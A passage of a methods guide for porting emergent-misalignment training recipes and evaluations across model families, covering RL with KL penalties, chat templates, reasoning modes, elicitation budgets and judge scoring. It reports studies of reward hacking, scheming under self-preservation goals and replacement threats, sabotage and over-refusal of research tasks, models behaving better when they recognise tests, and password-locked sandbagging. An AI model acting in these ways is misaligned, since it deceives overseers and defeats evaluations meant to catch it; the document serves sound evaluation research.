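Some model organisms are trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The number of updates a model needs therefore depends on how often it already produces the behavior. A model that exploits the grader in one answer out of 1,000 has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in its first 1,000 answers. For a model that does so in one out of 100,000, the chance is 1%. If both get the same number of updates, training could end before the second model has found an exploit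 to learn from. When two models show no reward hacking at the end of training, one may have hacked occasionally while the other never did, so a team should record how often each one hacked during training.

Many reinforcement-learning recipes also include a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the model's answers become less like those of the starting model. A coefficient β sets the penalty's strength. An open replication of earlier reward-hacking results found that a KL penalty changed what the model learned, so a team can't adjust β for each model as freely as the learning rate.

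The mathematics suggests why. If training runs to its optimum, the probability of an answer y is proportional to

p₀(y) × exp(reward(y) / β),

where p₀(y) is its probability in the starting model. Suppose hacking earns a reward of 1, and an honest attempt at a very hard task earns 0. Training then multiplies the odds of hacking by exp(1/β). With β = 0.2, that is a factor of 148. A model that started by hacking 1% of the time ends at 60%, while one that started at 0.1% ends at 13%. With β = 0.1, they end at more than 99% and 96%. The same two models look very different under the stronger penalty and nearly identical under the weaker one.

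More training can't overcome this limit, so if the target L* is 60% hacking, the second model can't reach it with β = 0.2. The penalty is part of the treatment, like the training data. So is the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. Both should stay fixed across models. If one model can't reach L*, the team can choose a weaker penalty, but then it has to retrain all the models and their controls with that penalty.

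## Chat templates, system prompts and reasoning modes

Each model family has its own chat template, with its own markers for turns and speakers. Suppose a training example consists of the question "How long should I boil an egg?" and the answer "Eight minutes." The published templates for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 add the following:

| Position | Qwen2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the question | a system turn that tells the model it is Qwen | a marker for the beginning of the text |
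| Start of the question | Qwen's start marker and the word "user" | Gemma's start marker and the word "user" |
| Start of the answer | Qwen's start marker and the word "assistant" | Gemma's start marker and the word "model" |
| End of each turn | Qwen's end marker | Gemma's end marker |

The question and answer stay the same for every model, but each model should get the chat markup its developer trained it on. Using Qwen's markers for Gemma would make the two texts identical, but the markers would be unfamiliar strings to Gemma.

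The chat template is therefore set by rule. The team should use the template that the developer published with that exact version of the model, in both training and testing. It should also save the exact rendered text, because developers sometimes correct a template after release and the model's name won't show which version of the template a run used. When a provider's service renders the text without showing it, the team can save only the messages it sent.

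### Role labels

A base model usually has no established assistant role, so researchers have to choose the speaker labels. Betley and colleagues trained a base model on insecure or secure code and labelled the speakers either User and Assistant or User_1 and User_2.

| Training data | User and Assistant | User_1 and User_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 58.2% misaligned | 5.6% misaligned |
| Secure code | 2.6% misaligned | 1.6% misaligned |

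The gap between insecure and secure code was about 56 points with an Assistant label and 4 points without one. This fits their hypothesis that the assistant's apparent intent produces the effect. When insecure code comes from "User_2" rather than "Assistant", it suggests something about a stranger in the conversation instead of the character who will later answer the test questions.

These percentages shouldn't be compared with GPT-4o's 20%. The slides don't define the measure, and the poster by Betley and colleagues labels it P(misaligned | chat template, finetuning data). Elsewhere on the poster, P is the probability a model gives to a single misaligned token, such as the letter of the option "AI should take over humanity". The 58% may be an average of such probabilities rather than the share of written answers that were misaligned. Neither the slides nor the poster names the base model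 or the test questions, and the experiment came after the conference paper was submitted.

It is also unclear whether the labels matter in training or in testing. If each model was tested with its training labels, "User_2" may have weakened what the model learned, or it may only have prompted a different kind of answer during testing. Training with one pair of labels and testing with the other would help distinguish these explanations.

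When a recipe is run on a new model, the flawed answer should go in the model's own turn, whatever the template calls that turn ("model" in Gemma, "assistant" in Qwen). Base models without a published template should all get the same plain labels. Differences between a base model and its instruction-tuned version may partly reflect their different templates.

### Five faults and how to notice them

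A run with any of these faults can still finish and produce a plausible score.

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Default system prompt for one family only | the rendered text contains words that are in none of the messages |
| No system role in the template | the system text turns up in the user's turn, or rendering fails |
| Loss on the wrong span | the tokens that count towards the loss don't spell out the answer |
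| No end-of-turn token in the loss | answers run on to the length limit, sometimes with an invented next question |
| Different templates in training and testing | two renderings of the same question differ |

The default system prompt can have a large effect. Qwen2.5-32B's template adds one that begins "You are Qwen" whenever the data has no system message, and the usual emergent-misalignment datasets have none. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) removed this prompt during fine-tuning and kept the other training settings. Misalignment fell on all three datasets, and by more than half on risky financial advice. The paper's explanation is that emergent misalignment needs a coherent assistant character to destabilise. If the template put the prompt back during testing, another possible explanation is that the model was tested with a prompt that was absent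 during fine-tuning. Under either explanation, the default prompt is an unintended difference when Qwen2.5 is compared with a model family that has none.

The recipe should specify the wording of the system prompt, because that wording is part of the message. Every model should get the same explicit system message, or none, in the harmful run, the control and the tests. Passing an empty message isn't always the same as passing none, since Qwen2.5's template includes an empty system turn when the message is empty. Llama 3.3's template adds a date, which is harmless for most recipes, but the collection Domingues and colleagues assembled includes datasets whose effect appears only when the prompt contains certain dates.

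Gemma 3 has no system role, so its template puts system text at the start of the user's first message. This matters for EMERGE, whose tests of deception, sycophancy and dangerous content include system prompts. In the deception tests, the system prompt sets up the scenario, and a model may give these instructions less weight when they seem to come from the user. Comparing each fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning removes part of this difference, but not any effect on how much fine-tuning changes the answers. A team can test whether prompt placement affects the ranking of models by putting the scenario in the user's message for all of them.

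Computing the loss on the wrong tokens changes what the model learns. If a question takes 60 tokens and its answer 240, a fifth of the terms in a loss over both come from the question, which is the same in the harmful and control data. That share can be much larger in coding datasets with long prompts and short answers. A missing end-of-turn token is easier to overlook in an instruction-tuned model, which could already end its answers before fine-tuning. The team should record how many answers end with that token and how many reach the token limit, for both the starting model and the fine-tuned one.

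Using different templates in training and testing probably makes a model look better behaved. *Conditional misalignment* tested a fine-tuned GPT-4o with three kinds of coding-related text in the prompt. Each raised the misalignment rate, and the two that looked most like code templates tended to raise it most. This evidence is indirect because the experiment changed the words around the question, not the template's markup. A common small mismatch is a doubled beginning-of-text marker, which appears when the template and the tokenizer each add one. The team can catch this by comparing token IDs as well as visible text.

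### Finding the answer by comparing two renderings

Published templates don't mark which tokens belong to the answer. Training software often searches for a family's markers, which needs separate code for each family and can fail silently when a template changes. Domingues and colleagues use a method that works for any family:

1. Render the conversation up to the point where the model would start its answer.
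2. Render the whole conversation, including the answer.
3. Check that the second text begins with exactly the same tokens as the first. If it doesn't, stop.
4. Compute the loss only on the tokens that the second text adds.

Suppose the first rendering of the egg example has 21 tokens and the second has 26. If the first 21 tokens are the same in both, the loss covers tokens 22 to 26, which are the answer and the end-of-turn token, so the model also learns to stop.

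The check can't detect a default system prompt, because the prompt appears in both renderings and they still match. Reasoning models need extra care because some templates put an empty reasoning block before an answer that has no reasoning. If only the second rendering contains that block, it becomes part of the answer span, and training teaches the model to skip its reasoning. The team should decode the selected tokens for a few examples per model and read them.

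### What switching reasoning off gains

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Their templates often have a switch for this, and in Qwen3 the off setting leaves an empty reasoning block. Four of EMERGE's eight models have a reasoning mode (Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-31B and the two Qwen3 models), and Domingues and colleagues switched it off so that all eight would generate answers in the same way. *Alignment Forecasting* also switched it off for every model that can run with or without reasoning, as did Costa and Vicente for Qwen3.5.

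Turning off the reasoning mode makes models with and without one easier to compare. It also matches the training data, where the answers usually follow the questions directly, and it costs much less. EMERGE allows 600 tokens per free-form answer, whereas a reasoning model may need thousands.

A reasoning model with its reasoning off differs slightly from a model that never had a reasoning mode. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on hard competition maths. The model solved 63% of the problems with reasoning on, using 11,394 tokens on average, and 24% with reasoning off. It still wrote 4,062 tokens on average with reasoning off, so it was probably doing much of its working in the answer. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) found that models that handle both images and text often include self-correction and repeated analysis in their visible answers when reasoning is off. In a misalignment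 test, such an answer could reach the token limit before its conclusion, or the judge could score a thought that the model later rejected.

### How far the two modes differ

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of harmful answers, and tested the same weights with reasoning on and off. He also trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning mode, with some of the same shares of harmful answers. One set of test questions measures self-interest by checking whether the model turns down resources or autonomy its task doesn't require. The table gives the fall in aligned answers relative to the same model trained only on correct advice, and the share of harmful answers to new medical questions.

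| Harmful share of training data | Self-interest: Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Harmful medical answers: Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points | – | 0% | 8% | – |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | – | 0% | 25% | – |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 | 2% | 42% | 26% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 | 4% | 51% | 40% |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 | 7% | 54% | 53% |

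At a 75% harmful share, Qwen looks far more resistant than Llama with reasoning on but clearly less resistant with reasoning off, even though Qwen's weights are the same in both tests.

The reasoning setting also changes how well the model seems to have learned the narrow task. After fully harmful training, Qwen with reasoning off gave harmful medical answers at almost the same rate as Llama, so the two are close to matched on narrow-task learning. With reasoning on, Qwen's rate was only 7%. A team that measured learning in that mode would conclude that Qwen had barely learned, and might raise the learning rate until Qwen was much more heavily trained than Llama. If the training answers have no reasoning, narrow-task learning should be measured with reasoning off.

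A little reasoning hid most of the change at the 75% share. In a separate experiment, Kaplan found a fall of 20.9 points with no reasoning and 4.7 points with at most 256 tokens of reasoning, even though most of those runs were cut off before the reasoning finished. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots also seemed to hide some of the change, but that result is less certain. The reasoning didn't seem to conceal bad intentions, since only 6 of 349 replies at this share had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer.

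One explanation Kaplan offers is that training on direct answers mainly changes how the model behaves when it answers directly, so having it reason at test time creates a mismatch with training. The developer's original safety training may also have more influence on the answer when the model reasons first. Fine-tuning on the same answers with reasoning included would help separate these explanations, but it would create a new dataset.

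This pattern comes from one 9-billion-parameter model and may differ in larger ones. *Thought Crime* (Chua et al., 2025), an earlier study that Kaplan describes, trained Qwen3-32B on subtly harmful medical advice with reasoning off and tested it with reasoning on. The model still gave misaligned answers, often after reasoning that read like a harmless justification. This agrees with Kaplan's result for fully harmful data, where some of the change was also still visible with reasoning on. But *Thought Crime* didn't test the same model with reasoning off, so it can't show how much of the change the reasoning hid.

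Reasoning can also make a model behave worse. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, gave harmful requests to four Qwen3 models that they had not fine-tuned:

| Model | Harmful responses, reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.9% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.7% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14.1% | 7.4% |

They report that long reasoning was often about how to complete the request and left out the harm. They also found attention heads in Qwen3-4B that attend to the empty reasoning block when the model refuses. Disabling those heads weakened the signs of refusal in the model's activations more than disabling random heads did. The empty block may therefore affect behaviour itself, and deleting it from the template would create a third condition.

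The two studies used different models and questions, so they don't contradict each other. Together they show that no fixed correction can convert results from one mode to the other. For Qwen3-32B, changing the mode alone moved the harmful rate by 15.5 points. A researcher who compared the starting model in one mode with the fine-tuned model in the other would mistake that shift for an effect of training.

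### Run both modes and report them separately

The first test run should have reasoning off for every model, using the switch in the published template. This run is better for comparing the effects of training on models with and without a reasoning mode. The second should use each model's native mode, which is its developer's default reasoning setting, because that is closer to what users will see. Both runs can use the same fine-tuned weights, but the starting model and the matched control also need testing in both modes.

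The native-mode run needs a rule for unfinished answers. In Kaplan's main experiments, the unmodified Qwen almost never ran out of its 8,000 tokens before answering. After training on correct advice, it ran out at least once on 30% of the test questions; the figure was 40% after fully harmful training. He discarded those attempts and asked again, up to three times. When he instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, the fall at the 75% share was 4.4 points, compared with 1.2 in the main experiment. The discarded attempts may have contained more of the misalignment. The report should give the token limit, the share of unfinished answers and how they were handled. The judge should score the final answer separately from the reasoning.

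If a model is misaligned only with reasoning off, it has learned the behaviour, but its default setting mostly keeps the behaviour out of its answers. An operator who turns reasoning off to save money removes that protection. If a model is misaligned only in its native mode, a study that tests every model with reasoning off will miss it. Some models can't run with reasoning off, so their results belong only in the native-mode comparison, and their entries in the reasoning-off comparison should be left blank.

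EMERGE's two least affected models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, both had reasoning turned off. If they behave like Kaplan's Qwen, turning reasoning off would have exposed misalignment, so it probably doesn't explain their low scores. Running the existing adapters in native mode would test this without new training.

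## Test scenarios and elicitation effort

Test questions may suit one model better than another, even when each model receives them in its own template. A team may adapt some parts of a test prompt to a new model, but not others.

The scenario, meaning the situation, the incentives and the options open to the model, should be the same for every model. For example, a model might be told that it works as a research assistant at an AI company, that it has to write training data to make another model accept being shut down, and that nobody will check the data. Every other model should then be told the same things. Elicitation, the effort to get a model to show what it has learned, may need to differ between models. For example, a new model might need different instructions for saving a file, a different number of answers or different follow-up messages.

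When it's unclear whether a change creates a different scenario, the team can ask whether it gives the model a new reason to misbehave. Adding a sentence that says the data will later be used to retrain the model itself gives it a new reason, so the scenario is different. Clarifying the instructions for saving a file leaves the scenario the same.

Rewording a scenario can change the results even when the facts stay the same. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) cites several studies in which paraphrasing benchmark questions changed individual answers but left average accuracy and rough rankings stable. Such changes are less likely to average out in a test with only eight questions. It is safer to write three or four wordings of each scenario in advance and use all of them with every model.

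### How a fixed prompt can miss a behaviour

Some tests let the model act through tools, for example by editing files or sending emails. If a model writes its tool calls in the wrong format, an attempted sabotage fails and may count as good behaviour. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on AI evaluation, warns that agent tests raise extra questions about reliability, scaffolding and the sandbox. The team should use each model's own tool format and run a harmless task to check that its calls work.

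A model may also refuse for a reason unrelated to the behaviour under test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave GPT-5 and three Claude models simulated research tasks that they could sabotage. The researchers found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help, for instance with research that would reduce a model's autonomy. A model that refuses most tasks has few opportunities to sabotage them, so finding no sabotage is weaker evidence about that model than about one that accepts every task.

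A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of being tested in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it, compared with 12.7% and 17.1% for the pre-release Opus 4.5. These counts miss cases where a model recognises the test without mentioning it. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. The paper also cites evidence that larger open models are better at recognising tests, which could make them look safer than small ones.

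More realistic scenarios can reduce how often models mention being tested. Souly and colleagues built a simulation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and every model they ran in it mentioned being tested less often than in the original setup. But a simulation of Claude Code may be a more natural setting for a Claude model than for Qwen. A team that makes a scenario more realistic should run every model on the new version and report how often each one mentions being tested.

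### Misalignment that standard questions miss

Some models behave well until a question resembles their training data. *Conditional misalignment* fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with harmless chat, then asked the models eight questions from Betley and colleagues, with and without a coding cue. The cue was a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string.

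| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No cue, up to 90% insecure code in training | below 0.4% misaligned | below 2.1% misaligned |
| Coding cue, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Coding cue, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

A team that asked only the plain questions would conclude that the recipe had barely worked on either model. The cue alone doesn't cause the misalignment, because GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with it before fine-tuning.

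The cue doesn't have to involve code. After training on a mix with 20% poisonous fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry.

A cue can also reveal a difference between two models that otherwise look alike. *Conditional misalignment* trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on Betley and colleagues' teaching-purposes data, which had caused no emergent misalignment in the original tests. It then presented the test questions as class material too. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average across seven seeds, while GPT-4o did so 0.3% of the time. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed close to zero, so the class-material wording alone doesn't explain the result.

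Some of these effects are very small. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless chats, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding cue. That is about ten of 2,400 answers, with 100 answers to each of eight questions on three seeds. If a new model gave misaligned answers at the same rate, a sample of only 240 answers would have a 37% chance of containing none.

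An auditor would struggle to guess such cues without knowing the model's training data, but a team porting a recipe has that data and trains every model on it, so it can ask them all the same cued questions. The report should keep the plain and cued results separate because a model that misbehaves only after a cue poses a different risk from one that misbehaves everywhere.

### What varied versions of a shared scenario show

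Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, tested five AI agents on 400 shared scenarios. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Each scenario contains a harmless short task, and its versions vary four factors:

- whether the agent has a long-term goal, such as preserving itself
- whether it is under pressure, such as a threat of replacement
- how much the prompt hints at a way to pursue the goal
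- whether anyone monitors its actions, or both its actions and its reasoning

Adding a long-term goal sharply increased scheming in all five agents. Qwen models schemed at close to the maximum rate after a light hint, while OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini needed detailed hints to reach similar rates. A study that used only light hints would therefore find a large difference between these models that nearly disappears with detailed hints. Monitoring actions alone increased scheming in several closed models, so the monitoring condition could also affect a comparison.

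How Ruan and colleagues selected their scenarios may explain part of the difference after a light hint. They ran candidate scenarios on four models, with a long-term goal and a light hint, and kept the scenarios in which at least one model schemed. Qwen3-32B was one of the four models and also judged whether scheming had occurred.

Keeping only the scenarios in which at least one of the original models schemes can bias a port. As a simplified example, suppose that model A schemes in 60% of the candidate scenarios and model B in 20%, that each model always reacts to a given scenario in the same way, and that their reactions are independent. The filter keeps 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 68% of the candidates. A schemes in 0.60/0.68 = 88% of those, and B in 29%. A new model that is exactly as prone to scheming as A, but wasn't used in the filtering, schemes in only 60% of them if its reactions are also independent,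 so it looks much safer than A. Real models probably react to many of the same scenarios, which would reduce the bias. A team can avoid the bias by choosing scenarios for their realism and clarity, without looking at which models misbehave.

### When a prompt creates the behaviour

Tests with detailed hints may measure how well a model follows a suggestion more than what it would do unprompted. Ruan and colleagues say that tests with explicit goals or hints measure the capability to scheme, while tests without them measure propensity, the tendency to scheme voluntarily.

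A prompt can create a tendency that the model doesn't normally show. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) used prompts to try to induce levels of risk aversion from −3 to 3 in GPT-4o, and measured −2.16 at the lowest setting and 2.37 at the highest. A team that found the most cautious of these prompts in a search and used only that one might conclude that GPT-4o is highly risk-averse.

Running the same prompt on the starting model and the matched control helps separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of training. Domingues and colleagues used this check because many of their test prompts target a particular misbehaviour and might produce it in any model. The near-zero change in their controls (see section 3) suggests the prompts alone didn't cause the rise in misalignment.

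An automated tester can change a scenario without anyone noticing. Souly and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 play the users and tools, with instructions to look for misalignment. Sonnet sometimes made harmless tasks more troubling, for example by changing "improve a model's maths" into training the model to solve homework problems instead of offering teaching advice. The tested models sometimes refused the changed task. Souly and colleagues removed the instruction to look for misalignment from some of their tests. Anyone porting the recipe should read a sample of transcripts from every model to check for similar changes.

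### How much effort uncovers a hidden ability

Researchers can get some idea of how much elicitation is enough by deliberately hiding an ability in a model and measuring how much of it a method recovers. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password.

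Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations usually worked. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because each answer contains less information. Poor demonstrations gave worse results no matter how many were used. Training on one kind of task could also unlock abilities hidden behind other passwords.

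Later work edits the model's activations instead of its weights. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tested eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their measure of success is

share of the gap recovered = (accuracy after elicitation − locked accuracy) / (unlocked accuracy − locked accuracy).

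They look for a direction v in the model's activations that separates the locked state from the unlocked one. At a few layers, they then replace the activation h with

h − (h · v)v + t·v,

where t is the typical unlocked value along v. This recovered 94 to 101% of the gap, about as much as fine-tuning, and two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction.

A simpler method, which sets the value along v to zero in every model, recovered 93% of the gap in Qwen3-4B but only 34% in Llama-3-8B and 26% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the locked value was −28 and the unlocked value 68, so zero was only 29% of the way between them. Accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly 31, and then rose steeply. Setting each model to its own unlocked value was therefore fairer than using the same number for all of them.

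Even the better method works less well on some models than others. Hofstätter and colleagues had concluded from an earlier benchmark that this kind of steering fails, so Le and colleagues tried their procedure on the locked models released with that benchmark. It recovered 99% of the gap in one Mistral model and 94% in another, but only 44% in Gemma-2-9B. A hidden behaviour could therefore be harder to find in Gemma even if someone porting a recipe made the same effort on all three models.

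Recent studies still set aside data for elicitation. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reserves 400 multiple-choice questions for supervision and tuning and uses five worked examples in every few-shot prompting test.

### What carries over from abilities to tendencies

Some practical advice applies to both. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends a suitable baseline, a pilot study and precautions against data leakage, and AISI's researchers record both failed and successful attempts. The protocol cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, so unequal effort could easily hide a real difference in ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has published similar guidelines, which it says could help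 with any evaluation that depends on a model's capabilities (METR, 2024). NAAIMES still refers readers to METR's example protocol.

METR's *autonomy evals guide* describes correcting easily fixable failures during testing, but this advice needs changing for misalignment tests. A refusal is an obstacle to remove when the aim is to measure ability, but it may be the good behaviour that a misalignment test is supposed to detect. A team can fix a broken tool call, but it shouldn't pressure a model until it stops refusing and then report the result as the model's ordinary tendency.

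Fine-tuning on demonstrations is also unsuitable for finding a tendency. One example can't teach a model to program, so a large improvement after one example suggests that the model already had the ability. But a few examples of hostile answers might either make a friendly model hostile or reveal hostility that was already there, and the results would look much the same.

Greenblatt and colleagues count an ability as present if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt can't supply the ability itself, as a French–English dictionary would in a translation test. For tendencies, the equivalent rule would exclude prompts that contain a request for the misbehaviour, approval of it, or a reason for it that isn't already in the scenario.

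Which prompts to allow also depends on the purpose of the test. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes estimating what a person could get a model to do from estimating what ordinary inputs might elicit during deployment. A developer worried about deliberate attacks can allow prompts such as "you are evil". Someone studying emergent misalignment is usually more interested in ordinary inputs and should exclude such prompts.

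### A two-stage protocol

In the first stage, researchers test every model on the same core scenarios. In the second, they search for better elicitation within a fixed budget. Both stages include the starting model, the matched control and the model trained on harmful data.

1. Write the core scenarios, their paraphrases and their cued versions, and fix the number of answers.
2. Check on harmless tasks that every model can read the instructions and use the tools.
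3. Run the core set on all three versions of each model, but don't read or score the answers yet.
4. Write separate development scenarios of the same kinds, and list what the search may change.
5. Search for the strongest prompt separately for each version of each model, with the same budget.
6. Run each winning prompt on the core scenarios, with all three versions of the model.
7. Score everything and report the core results and the search results separately.

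If the team doesn't read the core answers until the search is over, it can't adapt its prompts to the core scenarios. It can also compare results on the same scenarios before and after the search.

The search may change the wording around a scenario, the explanation of the tools, the layout and neutral follow-up messages, but not the goal, the incentives, the monitoring or the available actions. It also cannot supply the start of the model's answer, because a model that continues a harmful opening may only be completing the text.

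Here are invented results for one model on the core scenarios:

| Prompt | Starting model | Control | Harmful-data model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core wording | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Strongest prompt found for the starting model | 5% | 6% | 12% |
| Strongest prompt found for the control | 4% | 9% | 14% |
| Strongest prompt found for the harmful-data model | 3% | 5% | 21% |

With the core wording, the harmful-data model's rate is 4 points above the control's. With the last prompt, the gap is 16 points. That prompt also raises the control's rate by 3 points, so part of the harmful-data model's 15-point rise may come from the prompt alone. If each version gets the strongest prompt found for it, the gap is 21 − 9 = 12 points. The harmful training therefore seems to have had more effect than was visible with the core wording. If the rates in the last row had been 28%, 30% and 31%, the prompt would have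 produced most of the misbehaviour regardless of the training data.

### Setting the budget

An attempt can mean one version of a prompt, tested on every development scenario. With 20 scenarios and five answers to each, an attempt produces 100 answers, and a search of 30 attempts produces 3,000. At 1,000 tokens per answer, including the prompt, one search uses 3 million tokens. Three versions of each of five models need 15 searches, or 45 million tokens. Agent tests can use far more. At 40,000 tokens per run, the same 15 searches would use 1.8 billion, so the team would probably need fewer scenarios.

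The team should limit effort mainly by the number of attempts. With only a token limit, a model that writes four times as much per attempt would get about a quarter as many attempts. The team should still set a token limit, high enough for the wordiest model to finish, and report how many tokens each model used.

Staff time needs a limit too. A researcher who has worked with Qwen for a year may find better prompts for it in two hours than for an unfamiliar model in ten. A limit of eight hours per search would allow 120 hours for the 15 searches. Ideally, each person would work on every model, with the order of the models varied. METR hopes that a small, experienced team can do the level of capability elicitation its guide recommends within a month, though the guide calls the work labour-intensive.

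Restarted conversations also count as attempts. In the study by Souly and colleagues, the tester could go back to an earlier point and retry, often after the model had refused or mentioned a test. They report the outcome on the last branch, on any branch and averaged over all branches. If a model mentions a test on three branches but not on the fourth, the three results are 0%, 100% and 75% respectively. A model that refuses often may get more branches, and so more chances to misbehave on at least one. Researchers porting a recipe should fix the maximum number of branches and choose their main measure in advance.

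### Equal effort or effort until gains stop

Giving each model the same budget makes the comparison easy to describe, but the budget may be too small for some models. Searching until new attempts stop helping seems fairer to models that need unusual prompts. The percentages in the invented example below are the highest misaligned rates found so far on development scenarios.

| Attempts | Model A | Model B |
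|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 4% |
| 20 | 24% | 4% |
| 30 | 25% | 4% |
| 40 | 25% | 21% |
| 60 | 25% | 27% |

Suppose the team stops after 20 attempts that together add less than 2 points. It stops on A at attempt 40, with a rate of 25%, and on B at attempt 30, with a rate of 4%, though B would have reached 21% by attempt 40. Le and colleagues found a sudden rise in accuracy when they edited activations, which suggests that a jump like B's is possible, but prompt searches may not usually behave this way.

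Searching until gains stop can also give models different numbers of attempts, and extra attempts inflate the best score (see section 5). Equal effort is therefore better for the main comparison. The team can then continue the search on every model that is still improving or has an unexpectedly low score, and report the later results separately as the strongest effects found so far.

To check whether the search budget is large enough, the team can plant a behaviour with a known cue in each model, as researchers do with hidden abilities. One way would be to mix 20% insecure code with harmless chat. A colleague who knows neither the training data nor the cue then searches with the normal budget. If the misaligned rate is 0.4% on plain questions and 22.3% with the known cue, and the colleague finds a prompt that reaches 12%, the search has recovered (12 − 0.4)/(22.3 − 0.4) = 53% of the gap between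 the two rates.

A search that finds a planted behaviour may still miss others. Le and colleagues found that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning hide abilities along different directions in a model's activations. Failing to find the planted behaviour is more informative. If the search finds it in one model but not in another, the search budget is probably too small for the second model, so a low misalignment score there is weak evidence of alignment.

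## Scoring rules and model-specific baselines

The team calculates each model's misaligned rate from its answers to the test prompts and compares it with the same model's rate before training. The scoring rules stay fixed, so every model gets the same test items, rubric, judge version and thresholds, and the same treatment of refusals and incoherent answers. If one model had a stricter judge than another, part of the difference between their rates would come from the judges.

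Each model needs its own baseline, because models give misaligned answers at different rates even before fine-tuning. On EMERGE's deception questions, the rate before fine-tuning was 40% for Gemma-3-12B and 70% for Gemma-4-31B.

### The same answers under different rules

*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) rescored existing answers from fine-tuned models under different rules. With single scores from the judge's output, the misaligned rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether an answer exactly at the threshold counted. A team could therefore more than triple a model's reported rate by changing only the judge and the threshold rule.

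Small scoring choices can change the measured misalignment rate. If 3% of answers score exactly 30, changing the rule from "below 30" to "30 or below" adds three percentage points. The method used to get a score from the judge's output can also change the result. Suppose the judge gives a 60% probability to a score of 20 and a 40% probability to a score of 60. The most likely score is 20, which counts as misaligned under a cut-off of 30. The probability-weighted average is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 36, which doesn't count as misaligned.

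EMERGE's ranking of models is much less sensitive to thresholds. Domingues and colleagues recalculated it for 15 combinations of coherence cut-off (from 30 to 70) and misalignment cut-off (from 10 to 50). The lowest rank correlation with the original was 0.976, equivalent to a single swap of two neighbouring models, and only the four closely spaced models in the middle ever swapped. This is compatible with the result from Gupta and colleagues, who also changed the judge. EMERGE's scores average over many behaviours and datasets, and each pair of cut-offs applied to all the models, before and after training. The exact cut-off seems to matter less than using the same one throughout, but rates that two studies calculated differently still aren't comparable.

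The scoring rules include the judge's answer format. Domingues and colleagues had the same Llama judge score answers from 0 to 9 instead of 0 to 100. This changed the judge's classification of answers as misaligned or not in only 3.1% of cases, but made it worse at detecting refusals.

The context the judge receives is also part of the scoring rule. Some of EMERGE's sycophancy tests end with the user asking "Are you sure?" A judge that doesn't see the earlier conversation could mark a short but reasonable reply as incoherent. Adding the conversation to the coherence prompt fixed this.

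Keeping a rubric fixed also preserves its mistakes, so the team should check it before running the recipe on a new model. Gupta and colleagues audited DeceptionBench, whose judge reportedly agrees with humans 97.1% of the time. In 27 of its 150 scenarios, at least one version of the prompt left out a fact that the judge used to decide whether the model was lying. In one, the judge was given the fact that an internship didn't exist, but the tested model received only a request to advertise it. High agreement with human raters can't reveal this problem if the raters rely on the same reference answer.

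The checklist by Gupta and colleagues includes the judge's version, prompt and temperature, the number of scores per answer, the thresholds, how boundary cases are handled and how scores are combined. Anyone running the recipe on a new model can copy all of these from the recipe file.

### Questions, answer formats and refusals

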